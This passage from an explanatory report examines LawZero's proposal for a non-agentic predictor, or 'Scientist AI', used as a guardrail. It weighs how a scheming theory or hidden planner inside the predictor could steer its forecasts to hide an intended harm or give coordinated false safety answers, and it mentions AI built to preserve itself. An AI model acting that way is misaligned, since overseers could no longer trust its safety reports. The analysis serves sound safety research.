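At those odds, a schemer could hardly hide a danger. If the honest theory gives an action a 10% chance of harm and the schemer's theory gives it none, the weighted average is 9.99%. A schemer could more easily raise a false alarm. If the honest theory gives a one-in-a-million chance of harm and the schemer's theory gives a 100% chance, the average is about 0.1%, roughly a thousand times the honest figure. A false alarm might block a useful action, but it wouldn't get a harmful one approved.

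The objection becomes serious if the schemer's theory is only a few bits longer than the honest theory, or shorter. Simple laws can give rise to intelligent beings without describing them, so the extra length could be small. Nobody knows how to measure the extra length for theories of the whole world.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent without being one. If a theory containing such an agent had a lot of weight, the agent should appear in the predictor's explanations. The guardrail would also become more cautious, because the theory should predict harm. This reply works for a theory that openly forecasts what the agent will do, but not for one in which the agent controls the forecasts, since that theory would give a low probability to the harm the agent intends.

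### Beliefs that cannot be put into words

Asking a predictor for explanations helps only if it can report what it has inferred. In 2021, Paul Christiano and others called this problem eliciting latent knowledge and illustrated it with the example of a camera pointed at a diamond. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. A network that predicts the camera's recordings very well may have inferred that the diamond is gone, even though the recordings look normal.

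Suppose the developers train this network to answer the question "Is the diamond there?", using cases in which people know the answer. The network could learn to report what it has inferred, or it could learn to report what a person watching the screen would believe. Both methods give the right answer in every training case. They differ only in the cases where the owner most needs a correct answer, when the thief has fooled the person watching.

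LawZero's factual form is meant to separate what is true from what someone believes. "The diamond is there" is a hidden fact that has to help explain all the data, including the thief's later attempt to sell it, whereas "the guard believes the diamond is there" is a separate statement with its own probability. Bengio claims that a well-trained predictor would at worst leave out something it has inferred, rather than confidently deny it. He doesn't claim that the factual form solves the whole problem.

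That could be enough for a guardrail. If the predictor gives only a 60% chance that the diamond is there, the code can call someone to look. If the predictor fails to report some of its knowledge, the system would then be less useful because it would block harmless actions, but harmful ones would not look safe as a result.

A hidden planner could use beliefs that no sentence can express to steer the network's answers, even while the Explainer gives reasonable explanations. Bengio and colleagues reply that the planner would still have to give coordinated false answers about safety, and they expect such answers to be rare. That expectation depends on the same two factors, which nobody can yet calculate.

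*AI Safety* recommends combining LawZero's predictor with independent verification and operational controls. Because independent checks don't rely on the predictor's answers, they would be most useful for beliefs it can't or doesn't express. For example, the diamond's owner could open the vault.

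## Which uses survive without agency and which are lost

A predictor can estimate the probability that a diamond is still in a vault, but someone else has to open the vault. Most jobs involve both estimating and acting, so what people would lose by giving up agents depends on how much of each job is acting.

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues named three main uses for a Scientist AI: helping scientists, checking what agents propose to do, and helping to build more capable AI safely. People already use agents for many other purposes.

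| Work | A question for the predictor | Who supplies the goal and the action | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Will UK growth exceed 0.6% this quarter? | Whoever uses the forecast | The search for recent news |
| Ranking hypotheses | Will this drug treat this lung disease? | Scientists | Very little |
| Diagnosis | Does this patient have pneumonia? | Doctor and patient | Ordering tests and following up |
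| Judging a policy | Will emissions fall if the government adopts this policy? | Voters and officials | Very little |
| Checking an agent's action | Will this action cause harm? | The agent acts, and people set the limit | Nothing, but the agent remains |
| Gathering information | Would this document change the answer? | A person or a scaffold | Following up unexpected leads |
| Software projects of a day or more | Will this edit fix the fault? | A programmer or a scaffold | Most of the time saved |
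| Real-time control | Will the car hit the child if it brakes now? | A control program | Everything, if a person has to approve each action |
| Negotiation | Will the buyer accept this price? | A human negotiator | Bargaining without supervision |

### Forecasting contests

Forecasting is the easiest of these to measure, because events eventually show who was right. The forecasting website Metaculus runs contests between AI systems, known as bots, and ten professional forecasters. For each yes-or-no question, it compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

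score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

In the second quarter of 2025, the average score was −20.03, so the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. In summer 2026 it was −0.26, or about 0.3% less. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that chance could easily explain a gap this small (p = 0.935). Individual people still did better than individual bots, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

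Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots were in first, fourth and fifth place on 20 August. AI systems finished first and second in September, the first time an AI had won the contest.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records, on another benchmark, ForecastBench. The forecasting company Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores all came from a single exercise in 2024. This objection to ForecastBench is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus contests, where people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

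### How much the bots owe to searching

The leading bots search for news before they answer, and Metaculus's results don't show how well they would have done without searching. In its spring contest, Metaculus ran an older model, DeepSeek-R1, with eleven research setups. The version that did no research was not clearly worse than the best one.

Other experiments found larger effects. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports tests of a system with and without search. The tests used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

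| Questions | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | 0.123 | 0.114 |
| ForecastBench questions from prediction markets | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| 64 live prediction markets in August 2025 | 0.361 | 0.100 |

On the live markets, the system without search did much worse than if it had always answered 50%. Outdated knowledge is probably part of the reason. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, had a knowledge cutoff of May 2024, so it would have missed about two months of news before the first ForecastBench questions but more than a year before the live markets. Those markets also closed within days of the forecasts, so recent news may have mattered more than usual. The sample was small, at 64 questions.

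A market price can partly replace a search, because traders have already looked for relevant news. Without search, the model scored 0.116 on the ForecastBench market questions, which improved to 0.103 when it was given the market price (lower is better). But the price alone scored 0.096, so the model would have done better by repeating the price.

This makes some impressive results without search harder to interpret. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reproduces a ForecastBench ranking from April 2026 in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67.8 points with the crowd's forecast but no search. The best system that did its own searching scored 67.9, and the superforecasters scored 70.9. Gemini nearly matched the searching system, but only with help from people who may have done a lot of searching themselves.

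The most recent comparison, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), asked eight models 287 questions as if the date were 1 July 2026 and let them search only material published before then. To prevent leaks, another model reviewed each web page without seeing the question or its answer, and withheld 16% of them.

Search improved the accuracy of all eight models. The best model without search had about 19% less squared error than a constant 50% forecast, and the best with search had about 31% less. So a model using only its existing knowledge could achieve roughly three fifths of the largest improvement over that baseline. The gain from searching correlated much more strongly with how many pages a model read (0.83) than with its accuracy without search (0.24), though eight models are too few to be sure.

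Wang and colleagues also tested two models that developers had trained to give calibrated probabilities. Like LawZero's predictor, these models could not search. They did little better than always predicting 50%, which suggests that calibration can't make up for missing news.

With or without search, the models on average did worse than a constant 50% forecast on about a quarter of the questions. Some relied on unofficial reports over newer official statements, and others applied correct evidence to the wrong case.

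### Gathering information with a fixed procedure

A predictor without access to news would forecast badly, but something else could collect the news for it. *AIA Forecaster* compares a fixed procedure, in which a language model writes three search queries and then receives the results, with a more flexible one, in which the model can read the results and keep writing new queries.

With the better of two search services, the fixed procedure lowered the Brier score from 0.1230 to 0.1174, and the flexible one lowered it to 0.1140. The fixed procedure therefore achieved about 62% of the flexible one's improvement, but only 28% with the other service.

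A scaffold around a predictor could easily run the fixed procedure. It could also do some of the flexible searching if, after each document, it asked the predictor which query was most likely to change the forecast. Suppose an article mentions that a court has postponed a hearing. Three queries written in advance would not cover the new date, but the scaffold could search for it next. It would have more trouble with a search whose early steps seem useless, such as learning how a foreign court publishes its calendar before looking up the case.

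The experiment doesn't show how well this would work with a system that had never learned from rewards. An ordinary language model wrote the queries even in the fixed version, and a predictor that only returns probabilities would need another component to suggest them.

### When a person makes the decision

Ranking hypotheses loses very little without agency, because scientists can test the hypotheses themselves. Suppose a laboratory has 100 hypotheses, of which ten are correct, and can test only 20. If it chooses at random, it will find two correct ones on average. If a calibrated predictor gives 20 of the hypotheses a probability of 30% and the other 80 a probability of 5%, the laboratory can test those 20 and expect to find six correct ones.

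In diagnosis, the predictor estimates the probability p that a patient has a disease, and the doctor and patient decide what to do about it. Let C be the harm of treating someone who is healthy and B the harm of leaving someone who is ill untreated. Treatment is better when

p > C / (B + C)

If missing an infection is four times as bad as treating a healthy person, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of infection is above 20%. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5%. The predicted probability doesn't depend on how bad each error is, so the same estimate can be used for patients with different priorities.

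A doctor who only receives a probability still has to order tests and notice when a patient misses an appointment. The estimate also depends on what the doctor enters. If the doctor forgets to mention the patient's recent trip to the tropics, the predictor may give malaria a very low probability, which would be reasonable given the information entered but dangerous for the patient. A scaffold could prompt the doctor for the missing fact if its list of questions included travel.

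Using AI to judge a policy also leaves the decision to people, but the prediction is harder. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), the writer Scott Alexander argues that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The first remaining challenge he lists is conditional forecasting, such as predicting how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

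An official needs to know what a policy would cause, which a conditional forecast may not show. For example, a weak economy might help the opposition win an election and also make a crash more likely. Crashes would then be more common after opposition victories even if the new government did nothing to cause them. The official should ask for Q(crash | do(adopt the policy)), but a good record on ordinary forecasts is limited evidence that the answer will be right. The answer is also difficult to score, because if the government adopts the policy, nobody finds out what would have happened without it.

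### A thousand steps with a person in the loop

Having a person approve each action is practical when a project involves only a few decisions, but it becomes slow when a task has many short steps. For example, an agent that takes 1,000 steps of two seconds each finishes in about 33 minutes. If a person spends a minute checking each step, the task takes more than 17 hours.

| Arrangement | Total time |
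|---|---|
| No checks | 33 minutes |
| A person checks every 50th step | 53 minutes |
| A guardrail takes two seconds to check every step | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| The guardrail checks every step, and a person reviews the 1% it blocks | 1 hour 17 minutes |
| A person checks every step | 17 hours 13 minutes |

A faster AI would hardly help in the last case, because the checks alone take 16 hours and 40 minutes. A guardrail avoids most of this delay by calling a person only when it predicts too much harm. Checking only every 50th step is even quicker, but it leaves 98% of the steps unchecked.

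Whether 17 hours is too long depends on how long the work would take a person. METR measures task length by the time a skilled person needs. In March 2025 it found that the best model could complete tasks of about an hour roughly half the time. As of late 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

If the 1,000 steps replace an eight-hour day, each step saves a person about 29 seconds. Checking each step for a minute would therefore take about twice as long as doing the whole job by hand. If the steps replace two weeks of work, or 80 hours, each one saves almost five minutes, and one-minute checks are worthwhile. People who supervise software agents have a strong reason to review finished work instead of individual steps, but the agent has already acted by the time they review it.

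A predictor could still help with a long software project. A programmer might ask how likely an edit is to fix a bug without breaking anything else, or a scaffold could propose many edits and run the promising ones on an isolated computer. But the programmer could no longer hand over a vague request and come back the next day to a finished program, unless the scaffold could also plan the project. Adding that planning would restore much of the agency the design was meant to avoid.

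In laboratory science, faster approval makes much less difference, because a round of tests can take weeks. If AI helps scientists think of hypotheses faster than they can test them, the untested ones will pile up.

A laboratory in that position would benefit more from a better way to choose among its hypotheses than from an agent that produces more of them. A predictor could help it choose without acting on anything.

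### Control and negotiation

For some tasks, even one human check is too slow. A car traveling at 50 kilometers per hour covers more than 800 meters in a minute, so no passenger can approve each use of the brakes in time. A control program has to choose the action, but it can use a predictor to estimate the risk of each option.

The predictor would also have to answer in a fraction of a second, with no time to consider many sets of hidden facts. It would have to rely on its immediate answer, which is more likely to be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. A large general predictor may therefore be poorly suited to this job.

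A narrow agent might be better for a task like automatic braking. Bengio and colleagues accept that developers can make an agent less dangerous by restricting its knowledge, the actions it can take, or how far ahead it plans. A braking system can be restricted in all three ways, since it only needs to know about driving, can do little except slow the car, and needs to look only a few seconds ahead. People could give up general-purpose agents without losing this kind of automation.

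Negotiation can be slow enough for a person to make every decision. Suppose a seller will not accept less than $300,000 for a house, and a predictor estimates that the buyer has a 50% chance of accepting $340,000 and a 90% chance of accepting $320,000. If the seller can make only one offer, the expected gain over the $300,000 minimum is $20,000 for the higher price and $18,000 for the lower one. The seller might still prefer the safer offer, and the predictor is not trained to steer the seller toward either.

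Someone using a non-agentic predictor to help sell a house would still have to negotiate with buyers themselves, which is only a small loss for one sale. A company that negotiates thousands of small contracts a day would lose far more. It could let a scaffold choose the offers, but the scaffold and predictor together would then be an agent with the company's goal.

### What the public could not ask

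The limits that Fornasiere and colleagues would put on questions from the public could remove more uses than the lack of agency does. The researchers would allow only factual questions, exclude those about how agents behave, and block any answer likely to cause significant harm.

The factual form excludes requests to imitate someone, such as a speech in the style of a politician, and questions with no definite true answer, such as whether a hospital should treat younger patients first. The hospital could still ask how many patients would survive under each rule and make the moral judgment itself.

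The ban on questions about agents is much more restrictive, because people are agents. It would allow asking whether a drug kills a certain bacterium but might forbid asking whether patients will finish the treatment. Suppose a drug cures 90% of the people who take the full course and nobody else, and only half of patients finish it. The drug then cures 45% of the people who are prescribed it. A health service needs the 45% figure, which depends on patients' behavior. Epidemic forecasts likewise depend on whether people will stay home when they feel ill.

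Economics would lose most of its subject. In a country that buys a billion bottles of a sugary drink a year, a tax of ten cents a bottle would raise $100 million if nobody changed their habits, or $80 million if sales fell by 20%. Under a strict ban, the public could ask for the first figure but not how likely the second is. Sociology and political science would lose even more, since nearly all their questions involve how people behave.

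LawZero probably doesn't intend the ban to be this strict. Fornasiere and colleagues give "Will implementing this policy decrease carbon emissions?" as an example of a useful question, even though the answer depends on how companies and households respond. Their example of a forbidden question is the one about the expert chemist, so they may mainly want to stop users from getting a dangerous plan by asking the system to predict what an expert would do.

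One compromise would be to allow questions about large groups but not about individuals or experts. This would restore much of economics, including questions about the effect of the drinks tax. But it would also let a campaign ask how many voters would change their minds after hearing a particular false rumor, so the filter for harmful answers would have to block that question.

The filter could also remove some legitimate forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a guardrail should withhold predictions that would influence the world in unethical ways, and gave elections as an example. An election forecast can discourage people from voting, but political scientists also use such forecasts to test their theories. A research institute could perhaps receive the forecast on the condition that it publish nothing until after the vote.

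In medicine, the same answer can be harmless or dangerous depending on who asks. A nurse and a poisoner might both ask what dose of a common medicine is fatal. If they word the question identically, the filter can only estimate the risk across everyone who might plausibly ask it. Blocking the answer would protect some people from poisoning but could delay treatment for an accidental overdose. LawZero could give hospitals wider access, but somebody would have to verify who was asking.

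### Honest answers and bad intentions

Training a predictor without goals does not change its users' goals. The seller in the earlier example might ask the predictor how likely the buyer is to raise the offer if told about a rival buyer who doesn't exist. A truthful answer would help the seller lie, and a more accurate predictor would make this misuse more effective.

Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse the Scientist AI, and say its developers will have to restrict access and governments will have to regulate it. Restrictions on public access would block the seller's question, but would be less useful against a government that had full access and wanted to know which residents were likely to join a protest. Governments and large companies have many legitimate reasons to ask about behavior, so they would probably be among the first to seek an exemption.

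The plan to use the predictor for AI research creates a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues want it to help people build more capable AI safely, but they warn that some people may deliberately release an AI that tries to preserve itself. Either group could use a factual answer about which training method produces the most capable system, though only those who care about safety have a reason to ask about the risks too.

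Lack of agency makes some misuse harder. Someone who wants to defraud 1,000 people can tell an agent to do it, but with only a predictor they would have to write and send the messages themselves. But they could instead build a scaffold around the predictor to do this, and unlike a careful company, they would have no reason to slow it down with human checks.
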